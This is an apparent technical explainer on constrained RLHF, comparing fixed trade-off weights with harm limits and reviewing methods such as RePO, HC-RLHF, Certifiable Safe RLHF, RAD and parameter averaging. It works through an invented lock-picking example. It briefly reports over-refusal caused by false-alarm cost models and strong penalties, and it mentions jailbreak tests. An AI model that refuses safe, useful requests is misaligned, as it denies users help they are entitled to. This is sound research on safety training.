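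### The matching weight can leave a tie

Even if every assumption holds and the developer knows that the matching trade-off weight is 0.8, training on helpfulness minus 0.8 times harm doesn't produce the right policy, because the full and partial answers get the same score.

| Share of full answers (the rest partial) | Helpfulness | Average harm | Total at a weight of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | −1.0 | 6.8 |
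| 20% | 6.8 | 0 | 6.8 |
| 50% | 8.0 | +1.5 | 6.8 |
| 100% | 10.0 | +4.0 | 6.8 |

All these policies earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the 20% mixture. Changing the trade-off weight doesn't help, because any weight below 0.8 favours always answering fully, and a weight slightly above 0.8 favours always answering partially.

The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the problem. If Alice knows that Bob picks each move a third of the time, every strategy earns her the same average, so she might as well always play rock. But then Bob can start winning by switching to paper. To leave Bob nothing to gain by switching, Alice must also play each move a third of the time. Similarly, only the 20% mixture creates no pressure to change the multiplier.

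Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that this can happen in an ordinary task. An agent moves between a base and two sites. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. The best policy is to toss a coin at every step, which divides the time equally among the three places.

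No weighted reward teaches the agent to do this. Under such a reward, a step at the base earns 1 point and a step at each site earns that site's multiplier. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the two sites. If one is above 1 and higher than the other, the agent stays at that site forever. If both equal 1, every step earns the same, so every policy is optimal, whether right or wrong. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove more generally that the best policies under the limits always maximise the matching weighted reward, but that other policies may maximise it too.

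This also explains why the multiplier keeps cycling in the lock-picking example. The researchers prove that a policy's long-run averages meet the limits if the multiplier keeps adjusting while the agent is in use, and that this isn't guaranteed if the adjustment stops. In their simulation of ordinary alternating training, one multiplier passed 1 after about 382,000 rounds, but the policy's behaviour changed only about 8,000 rounds later.

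Their remedy is to make the multiplier an input to the policy, so the agent learns in advance how to act at every value. During use, a running record of how far the agent is from each requirement sets the current value. In a larger version with four sites, all 100 test runs met their requirements. A chatbot built this way would give one person lock-picking instructions and the next four a partial answer, depending on the total harm of its recent answers.

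The other remedy is to average the behaviour, not the parameters, of the policies from all rounds of training. The developer may therefore have to store every version and pick one at random for each request. According to the 2020 post, this randomness is hard to defend when someone asks why they got a particular answer. If a developer rules it out, just checking whether any policy meets a set of limits becomes NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case.

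Ties matter less for a real chatbot because it handles many kinds of request. If full and partial answers tie at a different trade-off weight for each kind, any single weight leaves only a few kinds tied. The model can then meet a limit on average harm by giving full answers to some kinds of request and partial answers to others, with little or no randomness.

### What the drift penalty changes

Language-model training usually also includes a drift penalty, which in theory breaks the tie by leaving exactly one best policy for each multiplier. The formula behind DPO gives that policy, with $r - \lambda c$ in place of the reward. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this to show that the matching multiplier identifies the right policy, provided the policy can be any distribution over answers.

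Suppose the starting model gives the full answer 50% of the time, the partial answer 30% and the refusal 20%. The table shows the trade-off weight that brings average harm to exactly 0, and what happens if the developer misses it by 0.01.

| $\beta$ | Matching weight | Full answers | Full answers if the weight is 0.01 too high | Full answers if it is 0.01 too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.154 | 21% | 21% | 22% |
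| 0.1 | 0.838 | 20% | 13% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0.804 | 20% | 0.2% | 97% |

With a strong penalty, the share of full answers changes gradually as the trade-off weight changes, and a fixed weight works well. There is still only one right policy when the penalty is weak, but a tiny error in the weight leads to a policy that gives almost all full answers or almost all partial ones. Bai and colleagues set the penalty's strength, $\beta$, to 0.001, although their scores were on a different scale. The penalty also changes which policy is best. At a $\beta$ of 1, about 3% of answers are refusals and helpfulness falls from 6.8 to 6.7, because the policy has to stay closer to the starting model.

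The remaining difference is between an ideal distribution and what a real network can represent. An earlier "one-shot" method calculates the matching multiplier from the same formula and then trains the model once. Zhang and colleagues instead train the model, measure how safe its answers are, adjust the multiplier and repeat. They prove that both methods come close to the best policy if the network can represent nearly any policy, and that the possible error in safety grows with the square root of how far the network falls short of this.

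They tested both methods on a 7-billion-parameter model, aiming to raise its average safety score by 3 to 9 points. The repeated method came closer to the targets, while the one-shot method tended to fall short of low targets and overshoot high ones. The one-shot method also produced less helpful models at the same level of safety. This is good evidence that measuring the trained model works better than calculating the multiplier in advance. But the same two models scored the answers in training and in this test, so the test shows only that the repeated method meets a limit on the cost model's score, which may differ from people's judgement of harm.

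Even with a drift penalty, the usual alternating updates may never settle. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, illustrate the cause with a simple game in which one player adjusts $x$ to raise the product $xy$ while the other adjusts $y$ to lower it. The solution is $x = y = 0$. If each player moves by 0.1 times the other's current number, the pair circles the solution and moves about 0.5% further away with each step, so after 100 steps it is 64% further away than at the start.

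Li and colleagues propose "optimistic" updates, which predict how the policy and the multiplier will change and use those predictions to correct the step. They prove that the last policy, usually the one a developer releases, then converges to the best policy, or close to it if the policy is a neural network.

### A good answer that no weight selects

Suppose the partial answer is less useful than before, with a helpfulness of 3 instead of 6. Its harm is still −1, so it is still the most helpful of the safe answers. At a trade-off weight of $\lambda$ the answers now score:

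- Full: $10 - 4\lambda$
- Partial: $3 + \lambda$
- Refusal: $1 + 3\lambda$

The full answer beats the partial answer when the trade-off weight $\lambda$ is below 1.4, and refusing beats the partial answer when $\lambda$ is above 1. Together these ranges cover every value of $\lambda$, so the partial answer never comes first. As $\lambda$ rises past about 1.29, the policy switches directly from giving instructions to refusing.

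A limit on average harm doesn't select the partial answer either. With a limit of 0, the best policy gives the full answer 43% of the time and refuses the other 57%, for an average helpfulness of 4.9. Always giving the partial answer is a worse policy by these averages, because giving the full answer 29% of the time and otherwise refusing causes the same average harm and has a higher average helpfulness, 3.6.

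A limit on each answer does select it. The full answer is over the line, and of the two that remain, the partial one is more helpful. SafeDPO aims at a limit of this kind. So the strongest reply to the sceptic applies to limits on single answers, while Safe RLHF's limit on the average shares the weakness of a trade-off weight. (What it means for safety that an average limit permits some harmful answers is a separate problem.)

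A developer can also make a single reward favour the partial answer by subtracting 100 points from any answer with harm above 0. The full answer then scores −90, the refusal 1 and the partial answer 3. Training still maximises one number, but that number isn't a weighted sum of helpfulness and harm. Ramirez and colleagues criticise fixed penalties, but they exempt penalties of this general type, which apply only when an answer breaks the limit.

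### Is one number enough?

Researchers have also had this argument about reinforcement learning as a whole. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that maximising reward is sufficient to produce the abilities people associate with intelligence. Their reward is a single number, which they say can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", different trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. They regard methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases.

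Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that the single reward is the special case, a list of rewards with one entry. They point out that no weighted sum can favour a compromise that lies in a dip in the Pareto front, as the weaker partial answer does when policies can't mix. A single number also can't express some strict priorities, such as a rule that any gain in safety, however small, outranks any gain in helpfulness. They also argue that an agent with separate scores can adapt faster when priorities change, and can explain a bad decision by showing which trade-off it made.

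The objection about dips is correct for weighted sums, but the 100-point penalty shows that it doesn't apply to some other single rewards. Vamplew and colleagues also accept that an agent maximising one number could in theory learn to handle several objectives, but they think building this ability in is more practical and safer. That is a reasonable claim about how to design AI systems, but it doesn't refute the claim that one reward could be enough in principle.

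Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, define a task as a ranking of all possible policies. They show that one reward can reproduce a ranking based on the averages of several rewards if and only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of those rewards. They compare this to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which says that if a group is indifferent whenever all its members are, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs.

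The goal "be as helpful as possible while keeping average harm under a limit" fails this condition except in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the limit. It ranks policies that break the limit only by harm, and those that meet it only by helpfulness. A weighted sum, by contrast, gives harm the same weight whether or not a policy meets the limit.

Whether a single reward is enough depends heavily on how a task is defined. If a task means making one chosen policy optimal, Skalse and Abate show that a single reward can do this for any policy that involves no randomness and doesn't change over time. They prefer a stricter definition, in which the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best one. Suppose a developer has two candidate models, one with helpfulness of 7 and average harm of +0.5, and the other with helpfulness of 6 and average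 harm of −0.5. At the matching trade-off weight of 0.8, they score 6.6 and 6.4, so the model that breaks the harm limit gets the higher score. Paternain and colleagues can therefore be right that the best achievable score is the same under both methods, even though the methods can lead to different choices between real models.

Other work reaches similar conclusions about the "reward hypothesis", the idea that all goals amount to maximising the expected total of one reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) lists the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without confirming or rejecting it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the hypothesis must give up goals that can't be compared or measured on a common scale. Someone who believes that no amount of helpfulness can make up for a certain kind of harm has such a goal.

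*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that a reward that depends only on the current situation and action cannot express some tasks. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) uses an example from that paper in which an agent alternates between two situations and can take action A or B in each. The agent behaves acceptably only if it takes A in one situation and B in the other. A single reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal must make A and B equally good in each situation, so always taking A becomes optimal too. Two limits solve the problem by setting a minimum and a maximum for how often the agent takes B.

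### A price or an outcome

For most developers, the practical difference probably matters more than these theorems. A limit lets developers specify the outcome they want, rather than a weight for how much of one goal to trade for another. Ramirez and colleagues argue that a penalty's coefficient "has no meaning on its own", so developers usually have to find it by trial and error. In one of their examples, at least half of a network's parameters had to be set to zero. Finding a suitable coefficient took seven full training runs, while earlier work had met the same kind of target in one run by adjusting a multiplier.

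They also trained a simple classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed coefficients across six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 values to set how fast the multiplier adjusts, 15 came within a percentage point. The researchers acknowledge that a finer search would probably have found a coefficient that worked, so the result shows only that a fixed coefficient is harder to tune.

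A stated limit also makes changes easier to notice. Anyone who reads the specification can see that raising the limit on average harm from −3 to 0 loosens the requirement, whereas lowering a trade-off weight from 1.2 to 0.8 can pass for routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues recommend limits only for non-negotiable requirements. For a softer preference, such as a friendlier tone, a limit may set a sharper cutoff than the developer intends. A model that meets a limit on its training prompts may also break it on new ones, though a fixed trade-off weight has the same problem.

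The difference between a fixed weight and a harm limit is clearest when the reward scale changes. Suppose a developer retrains the reward model on labels from more consistent annotators, and every helpfulness score doubles. The lock-picking answers now score 20, 12 and 2 for helpfulness, with the same harm as before. With a trade-off weight of 1, the partial answer used to win by 7 to 6, but now the full answer wins by 16 to 13. Under a limit of 0, the matching multiplier doubles from 0.8 to 1.6 and, leaving the drift penalty aside, the best policy is still 20% full answers and 80% partial ones. The limit does depend on the harm scale. If every harm score doubled instead, a limit of 0 would mean the same as before, but a limit of −3 would be only as strict as −1.5 used to be.

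## What does a limit on average harm leave unprotected?

A model can meet a limit on average harm and still give many unsafe answers, as long as its other answers are safe enough to bring the average down. In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues wanted to make every answer safe, but they trained with a limit on only the average. Setting that limit below zero makes harmful answers less likely but doesn't rule them out.

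### How safe answers pay for unsafe ones

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model's answers to two prompts have harm scores of −10 and +5, where a score above 0 is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though one of the two answers is unsafe.

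The same thing can happen with a more ordinary set of prompts (the costs here are invented):

| Prompt | Answer | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| How long should I boil an egg? | Cooking time | −5 |
| What is compound interest? | Explanation | −5 |
| Can you shorten this email? | Shorter email | −5 |
| How do I pick the lock on my front door? | Full instructions | +4 |
| How do I read my neighbour's email? | Working method | +5 |
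| **Average** | | **−1.2** |

Without the prompts about compound interest and shortening an email, the same model giving the same answers would average +1.3 and break the limit.

This is a poor exchange because making a harmless answer even safer does almost no good. If we read costs as probabilities, annotators would call an answer with a cost of −5 unsafe less than 1% of the time, and one with a cost of −10 even less often. Lowering the cost from −5 to −10 therefore protects hardly anyone, but it allows 5 more points of harm elsewhere.

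The mix of prompts also changes what a limit permits. Suppose some prompts are everyday ones, whose answers each have a cost of −5, and the rest are lock-picking requests with the three possible answers used earlier. The table shows how often the most helpful policy within the limit gives full lock-picking instructions.

| Everyday prompts in the mix | Limit of 0 | Limit of −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0% |
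| 20% | 45% | 0% |
| 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 60% | 100% | 20% |
| 80% | 100% | 100% |

With no everyday prompts, a limit of 0 gives the same 20/80 mixture of full and partial answers as before. When 80% of prompts are everyday ones, even the stricter limit has no effect on answers about lock-picking.

Dai and colleagues adjusted their mix of everyday prompts, safety prompts and attacks before each round of training, so a limit of −3 didn't mean quite the same thing in the second and third rounds.

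Peng and colleagues tested whether it matters in practice that safe answers can offset unsafe ones in the average. They started with a model whose average harm was already below the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training with a limit on average harm didn't make the model any safer, but training that penalised each unsafe answer made such answers less frequent.

### Penalising each unsafe answer

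The method behind that second result is rectified policy optimisation, or RePO. It counts only the harm above zero:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\; \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C, 0)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

An answer with a harm score of −10 now counts as 0, so it can't offset harm elsewhere. In the two-prompt example, the average harm that training penalises is +2.5 instead of −2.5. This average is zero only when every answer is safe, and Peng and colleagues prove that solving the problem with this average is equivalent to solving the one with a limit on every answer.

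RePO raises $\lambda$ in proportion to the average excess and never lowers it, whereas Safe RLHF lowers its multiplier when the model is within the limit. Peng and colleagues avoid an ordinary multiplier because the theory behind it requires a policy strictly inside the limit, meaning one with an average excess below zero, and no such policy can exist.

In the lock-picking example, the full answer scores $10 - 4\lambda$, while the partial answer and the refusal always score 6 and 1. The partial answer scores highest once $\lambda$ passes 1, and the refusal never does, however high $\lambda$ goes. The weaker partial answer, with a helpfulness of 3, would score highest in its place once $\lambda$ passes 1.75, even though no weighted sum of helpfulness and harm selects it.

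In practice, the researchers capped $\lambda$ to keep training under control, which weakens the guarantee for answers just over the harm threshold. An answer with a helpfulness score of 10 and a harm score of 0.1 would score higher than the original partial answer until $\lambda$ reached 40.

The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with both methods, using the same data and scoring models:

| Training | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
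|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42% | 22% | – |
| Safe RLHF | 77% | 46% | −1.20 |
| RePO | 91% | 69% | +0.16 |

The Safe RLHF model's average cost was −6.9, far below the limit of zero, yet 23% of its answers exceeded that limit. RePO did much better according to both judges. But the cost model it was trained against still rated 9% of its answers unsafe, so the guarantee for every answer applies to the ideal solution, not the trained model. GPT-4 and the cost model judged mostly different prompts, so disagreement between them explains only part of the gap between the two safety columns.

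### A confidence bound and a final test

Another weakness is that developers can only estimate the average from a sample, so a model may meet the limit on the answers they checked but break it in use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called HC-RLHF.

They set some prompts aside before training. On the remaining prompts, they train the policy under a deliberately pessimistic limit, which adds a margin to the measured average. The margin grows with the spread of the costs. They then run the trained model on the prompts they set aside and calculate an upper bound on its true average cost:

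$$U = \bar{C} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\bar{C}$ is the average cost of the $m$ test answers, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $t$ comes from Student's t-test. If the developer accepts a 10% risk of error, $t$ is about 1.28. The method releases the model only if $U$ is within the limit, and otherwise reports "No Solution Found".

Suppose the average is −0.2, the standard deviation is 5 and the limit is 0. With 1,000 test answers, $U$ is just above 0 and the model fails. With 4,000, $U$ is about −0.1 and the model passes. The model is the same in both cases, but the larger sample gives enough evidence to release it.

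The researchers prove that the method has at most a chosen probability, here 10%, of releasing a model whose true average harm exceeds the limit. The proof assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for large samples. It also counts "No Solution Found" as a safe result, but if the developer then goes back to the starting model, that model may be less safe than the one that failed.

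This guarantee covers only the average, so answers with low harm scores can offset harmful ones. If half of a model's answers score −10 for harm and half score +5, $U$ would be about −2.2 with 1,000 test answers, so the model would easily meet a limit of 0 even though half its answers exceed it.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF never released a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, this would happen only about 4% of the time, so the result fits the theory. The researchers also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. They ran each comparison only once, so the results are weak evidence of how often either method would fail.

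### A fixed penalty and a new cost model

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the model breaks the limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}[C] - b\big)$$

This formula resembles RePO's but applies the steps in a different order. RePO removes negative costs before averaging, whereas Certifiable Safe RLHF averages first, so safe answers can still offset unsafe ones. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their method enforces safety on average, and argue that a limit on every answer would make training brittle.

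They prove that the best policy for this formula exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ if $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible helpfulness score. If helpfulness runs from 0 to 10, guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.01 requires a $\lambda$ of 1,000. (If scores can also be as low as −10, the argument needs twice that.) In practice, the researchers tried several values and chose a moderate $\lambda$. With a $\lambda$ of 30 and the same range of helpfulness, the theorem guarantees only that the excess is at most 0.33, which is large because their cost model scores harm from 0 to 1.

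The change to the cost model matters more. Safe RLHF's cost model learns from rankings as well as safety labels, and Pandit and colleagues argue that the rankings can outweigh the labels. Five answers to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five labels. In their calculation, a safe answer that repeatedly ranks as more harmful than another safe answer gets a cost of about +0.1, which counts as unsafe. The calculation assumes that all ten comparisons are between those two answers, so it probably exaggerates the problem.

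They also found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to alarming words. In one example, a novelist asked how a character could realistically pick a basic lock, and the answer was that this is impossible without a lockpick, so the character should call a locksmith or wait. Safe RLHF's cost model scored that answer 0.80 on a scale where 1 is the most harmful. Their own cost model, trained only on answers labelled harmful or harmless, scored it 0.05.

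To separate the two changes, the researchers trained four models and had people judge the answers:

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | Fixed penalty | **93.6%** | **90.3%** |

The new penalty alone raised the share of safe answers by 6 percentage points and the new cost model alone raised it by 11, but together they raised it by 30. The gains may be smaller on other prompts, because the researchers tested on their own collection, which they built partly to expose the weaknesses of older cost models. Still, the experiment suggests that developers can gain at least as much from measuring harm better as from changing how training limits it.

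### Limiting the whole distribution of harm

Two models can have the same average harm score and very different worst cases. If every answer from one model scores −1, and another model's answers score −2 nine times out of ten and +8 the rest of the time, both models average −1. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) distinguishes them by averaging only the worst part of the distribution. For the worst tenth of answers, it is −1 for the first model and +8 for the second. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier use of this idea, in which training maximises the average reward of the worst fraction of answers instead of all of them.

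Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, generalise this in a method called RAD, short for Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance. They sort the costs of the trained model's answers from lowest to highest and do the same for a reference model, usually the starting model. Ideally, the trained model's cost would be no higher at any rank, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. Training uses a looser requirement:

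$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(0,\; Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q) - Q_{\pi}(q)\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

$Q(q)$ is the cost at rank $q$, where 0 is the safest answer and 1 is the most harmful. The weighting $w(q)$ sets how much each rank counts, and $\kappa$ is the improvement the developer requires. The researchers set $\kappa$ to 10.

The formula adds up improvements but ignores ranks where the trained model is worse. An invented example with four answers shows the gap this leaves:

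| Rank | Reference cost | Trained cost | Improvement counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | −6 | −30 | 24 |
| Second | −2 | −20 | 18 |
| Third | +2 | −4 | 6 |
| Most harmful | +6 | +12 | 0 |

If all ranks count equally, the average improvement is 12 and the model passes, although its most harmful answer has become worse. If only the most harmful quarter counts, the improvement is zero and the model fails. The choice of $w$ therefore determines whether safe answers can compensate for unsafe ones.

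The researchers acknowledge that meeting this requirement doesn't prove dominance. If the trained model is no worse at any rank, they can prove that its weighted harm is at least $\kappa$ lower than the reference's. They say any ranks where it is worse typically matter less as training proceeds.

One experiment compared Safe RLHF with seven weightings on a 3-billion-parameter model, running each three times. The cost model scored 55% of the starting model's answers as safe, and 93% of the answers after Safe RLHF.

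| Ranks that count | Safe answers | Helpfulness compared with Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| All equally | 92% | Similar |
| Mainly one chosen rank | 88% | Lower |
| Only the most harmful share (CVaR) | 97% | Lower |
| All, rising in a straight line with harm | 94% | Lower |
| Three other weightings that favour harmful ranks | About 96% | Similar |

Two of RAD's seven versions produced safe answers less often than Safe RLHF, although the researchers conclude that RAD consistently produces them more often. The version that weighted all ranks equally did no better than a limit on the average, so most of the benefit seems to come from focusing on the most harmful answers. By design, the CVaR version's answers scored as more harmful on average than Safe RLHF's, but its worst answers scored as less harmful.

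### What the guarantees depend on

All these guarantees apply to the cost model's scores, which can be wrong. When people checked 898 answers that Pandit and colleagues' cost model had rated safe, they judged 56 of them, or 6%, to be unsafe. A policy that kept every answer within the limit could still give harmful answers that the cost model rates safe, and training might favour those answers if they were more helpful.

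A cost model can also mistake safe answers for unsafe ones, which leads to over-refusal. On 1,000 labelled answers, Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model caught all 534 unsafe ones but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. Its accuracy of 58% was far below the 85 to 96% that Dai and colleagues reported, so the two groups may have used the model or its cut-off differently. If a cost model does raise many false alarms, a limit on every answer gives the model being trained a reason to refuse each time. A limit on the average creates less pressure to refuse, because other safe answers can offset a false alarm.

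A more basic problem is that HC-RLHF's cost model learns only from rankings, without the safety labels that would make zero the line between safe and unsafe. Its 90% guarantee that the average cost is below zero therefore has no fixed connection to what people call safe. This affects RAD less because it compares the costs of two models, and adding 5 to every cost wouldn't change the difference between them.

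The guarantees also assume that people will send the same kinds of prompts after release as before. If everyday prompts become a smaller share of the mix, an unchanged model can exceed a limit on average harm. The HC-RLHF paper warns that harmful prompts may become more common after training and that users may reword requests to avoid detection. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern about a multiplier that developers calibrate on a small set of prompts.

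A limit on each answer doesn't depend on the mix of prompts in the way a limit on average harm does, because no number of safe answers to everyday prompts can offset an unsafe one. But training can enforce the limit only on the prompts it samples.

Jailbreaks are the hardest test of this assumption because attackers look for prompts that training missed. On 120 jailbreaks that neither model had seen, 98 of Safe RLHF's answers and 14 of Certifiable Safe RLHF's were rated unsafe. The cost model that rated the answers had also helped train Certifiable Safe RLHF, so the comparison favours that method. Pandit and colleagues caution that their models may not stay safe as jailbreaks evolve.

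The researchers tested RAD on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts they hadn't used in training, with GPT-4o-mini as an independent judge. One version that emphasised harmful ranks was less harmful than Safe RLHF on 30% of prompts and more harmful on 21%, with ties on the rest. The version that weighted all ranks equally was less harmful than Safe RLHF on 38% and more harmful on 40%. Concentrating on the worst answers seems to help somewhat with unfamiliar attacks, but much less than the word "guarantee" might suggest.

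The same caution applies to *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025), which steers a model's answers as they are generated and guarantees safety with a probability approaching one. This method also defines safety through a cost function, so the guarantee depends on how well that function measures harm.

### What stricter limits cost in helpfulness

Stricter limits don't always make a model less helpful. RePO's models scored slightly higher for helpfulness than the models they started from, while Safe RLHF's scored lower. One likely reason is that RePO stops rewarding extra caution once an answer is safe, so training can then make the answer more useful. GPT-4 also rated HC-RLHF more helpful than Safe RLHF, by 55% to 30% on 100 prompts. However, GPT-4's instructions were similar to those in the original Safe RLHF tests, which partly mixed helpfulness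 with harmlessness.

Helpfulness drops most clearly when developers push hardest for safety. Of the three RAD versions that lost helpfulness, two were safer than Safe RLHF. The third, which concentrated on a single rank, was not safer, although its results varied widely between runs.

Pandit and colleagues saw a similar effect when they changed the penalty $\lambda$ in Certifiable Safe RLHF. When $\lambda$ varied between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreaks remained unsafe. When they fixed it at 30, the cost model rated every answer safe, including those to jailbreaks, but many answers became much less helpful because training also suppressed borderline answers that were safe and potentially useful.

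## Can the balance be chosen after training?

A developer who finds that a penalty of 30 makes the model too cautious has to train the policy again with a smaller penalty. Several methods avoid this by letting the developer set the balance after training. Some mix the parameters of separately trained copies, some train one model that takes the balance as an input, and some adjust the balance while the model generates its answer. These methods require more training runs, use more memory or run more slowly.

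| Method | What training has to produce | Where the balance enters | Extra cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter averaging | One policy per quality | When the developer mixes the parameters | None |
| Preference vectors | Two policies per quality | When the developer adds the vectors to the starting model | None |
| Conditioned model | One policy | In the prompt or in a few reserved parameters | Almost none |
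| Combined decoding | One policy per quality | At every word of the answer | Every policy has to run |
| LARA with best-of-20 | A reward model and a cost model | When a program picks one of several finished answers | Twenty answers for every one used |

### Averaging the parameters of two copies

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, start with one model that can already follow instructions and train a separate copy of it for each reward. One copy might learn to maximise helpfulness and the other harmlessness. The developer then averages their parameters:

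$$\theta_m = m\,\theta_1 + (1-m)\,\theta_2$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the parameters of the two copies, and $m$ is a mixing coefficient between 0 and 1. A parameter that is 0.50 in the first copy and 0.60 in the second becomes 0.575 when $m = 0.25$. The result is one network the same size as either copy, so it answers just as quickly. The developer can try several values of $m$ on test prompts and change $m$ later without any training.

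A network's behaviour isn't proportional to its parameters, so averaged parameters needn't produce in-between behaviour. Rame and colleagues rely on two working hypotheses. The first is that on every reward $R_k$, the averaged model scores at least as well as the same average of the copies' scores:

$$R_k(\theta_m) \;\ge\; m\,R_k(\theta_1) + (1-m)\,R_k(\theta_2)$$

The second is that the averaged models cover the whole Pareto front:

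$$\big\{\big(R_1(\theta_m),\, R_2(\theta_m)\big) : 0 \le m \le 1\big\} = \text{Pareto front}$$

Suppose the helpful copy always gives full lock-picking instructions and the harmless copy always refuses. The first hypothesis implies only that, at a coefficient of 0.5, the averaged model will do at least as well as choosing between the two copies by coin toss. The second hypothesis is much stronger, because it requires some coefficient to produce a model that always gives the partial answer, which neither copy ever gives.

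Both hypotheses depend on a shared, well-trained starting model. Two networks can do the same calculation with very different parameters. If one computes 6 as 2 × 3 and the other as −2 × −3, averaging their parameters gives 0 × 0. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, point out that something similar can happen in a language model's attention layers, where reversing the signs of two matrices leaves behaviour unchanged but ruins the average of the two versions. Copies of one model start with identical parameters, and Rame and colleagues argue that pre-training keeps them from drifting far apart. They prove that both hypotheses approximately hold in a simplified case with quadratic rewards, but rely on experiments for real networks.

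Starting the copies from the same model doesn't guarantee that averaging them will work either. Shi and colleagues prove that, with the usual drift penalty, in some cases no average of the copies is the best policy for the balance the developer wants.

Rame and colleagues compared averaging with doing a separate training run for each balance. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise texts, with one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. They scored each method by the area between its curve and an ideal point, so lower scores are better. On news articles, averaging scored 0.367 and the separate runs scored 0.340, which makes averaging about 8% worse. On Reddit posts, averaging scored 1.176 and the separate runs scored 1.186, which makes averaging about 1% better. Averaging needed only two training runs.

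This is weak evidence about helpfulness and harm. Rame and colleagues tested a chat assistant, but their reward models, which differed in design and training, all scored whether the answer was adequate, and none scored harm separately.

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, ran the harder test on Llama 2 7B, using Anthropic's data with one reward for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Separate weighted runs consistently beat averaging, but they took more than twice as much compute, with 1,477 GPU hours for five balances compared with 623 for the two copies used in averaging. A sixth balance would take roughly 300 more hours with separate runs and no extra training with averaging. The paper proposes its own rival to averaging, but that method wasn't part of this comparison, so there is little reason to distrust the result.

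### Preference vectors

With two averaged copies, a larger share for helpfulness means a smaller share for harmlessness. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) gives each quality its own coefficient, so a developer can raise both.

They use DPO to train four copies of a model. Two learn from ordinary comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The other two learn from the same comparisons with the labels swapped, which makes one copy unhelpful and the other harmful. Subtracting each bad copy from its good counterpart gives a preference vector, a list of changes to every parameter:

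$$\phi_{\text{help}} = \theta_{\text{helpful}} - \theta_{\text{unhelpful}}, \qquad \phi_{\text{safe}} = \theta_{\text{harmless}} - \theta_{\text{harmful}}$$

The developer adds both vectors to the starting model, each multiplied by a coefficient $\eta$:

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{start}} + \eta_{\text{help}}\,\phi_{\text{help}} + \eta_{\text{safe}}\,\phi_{\text{safe}}$$

Suppose one parameter is 0.50 in the starting model, 0.56 in the helpful copy, 0.46 in the unhelpful one, 0.47 in the harmless one and 0.51 in the harmful one. Its entry is +0.10 in the helpfulness vector and −0.04 in the harmlessness vector. With both coefficients at 1, the parameter becomes 0.56. Doubling the harmlessness coefficient lowers it to 0.52.

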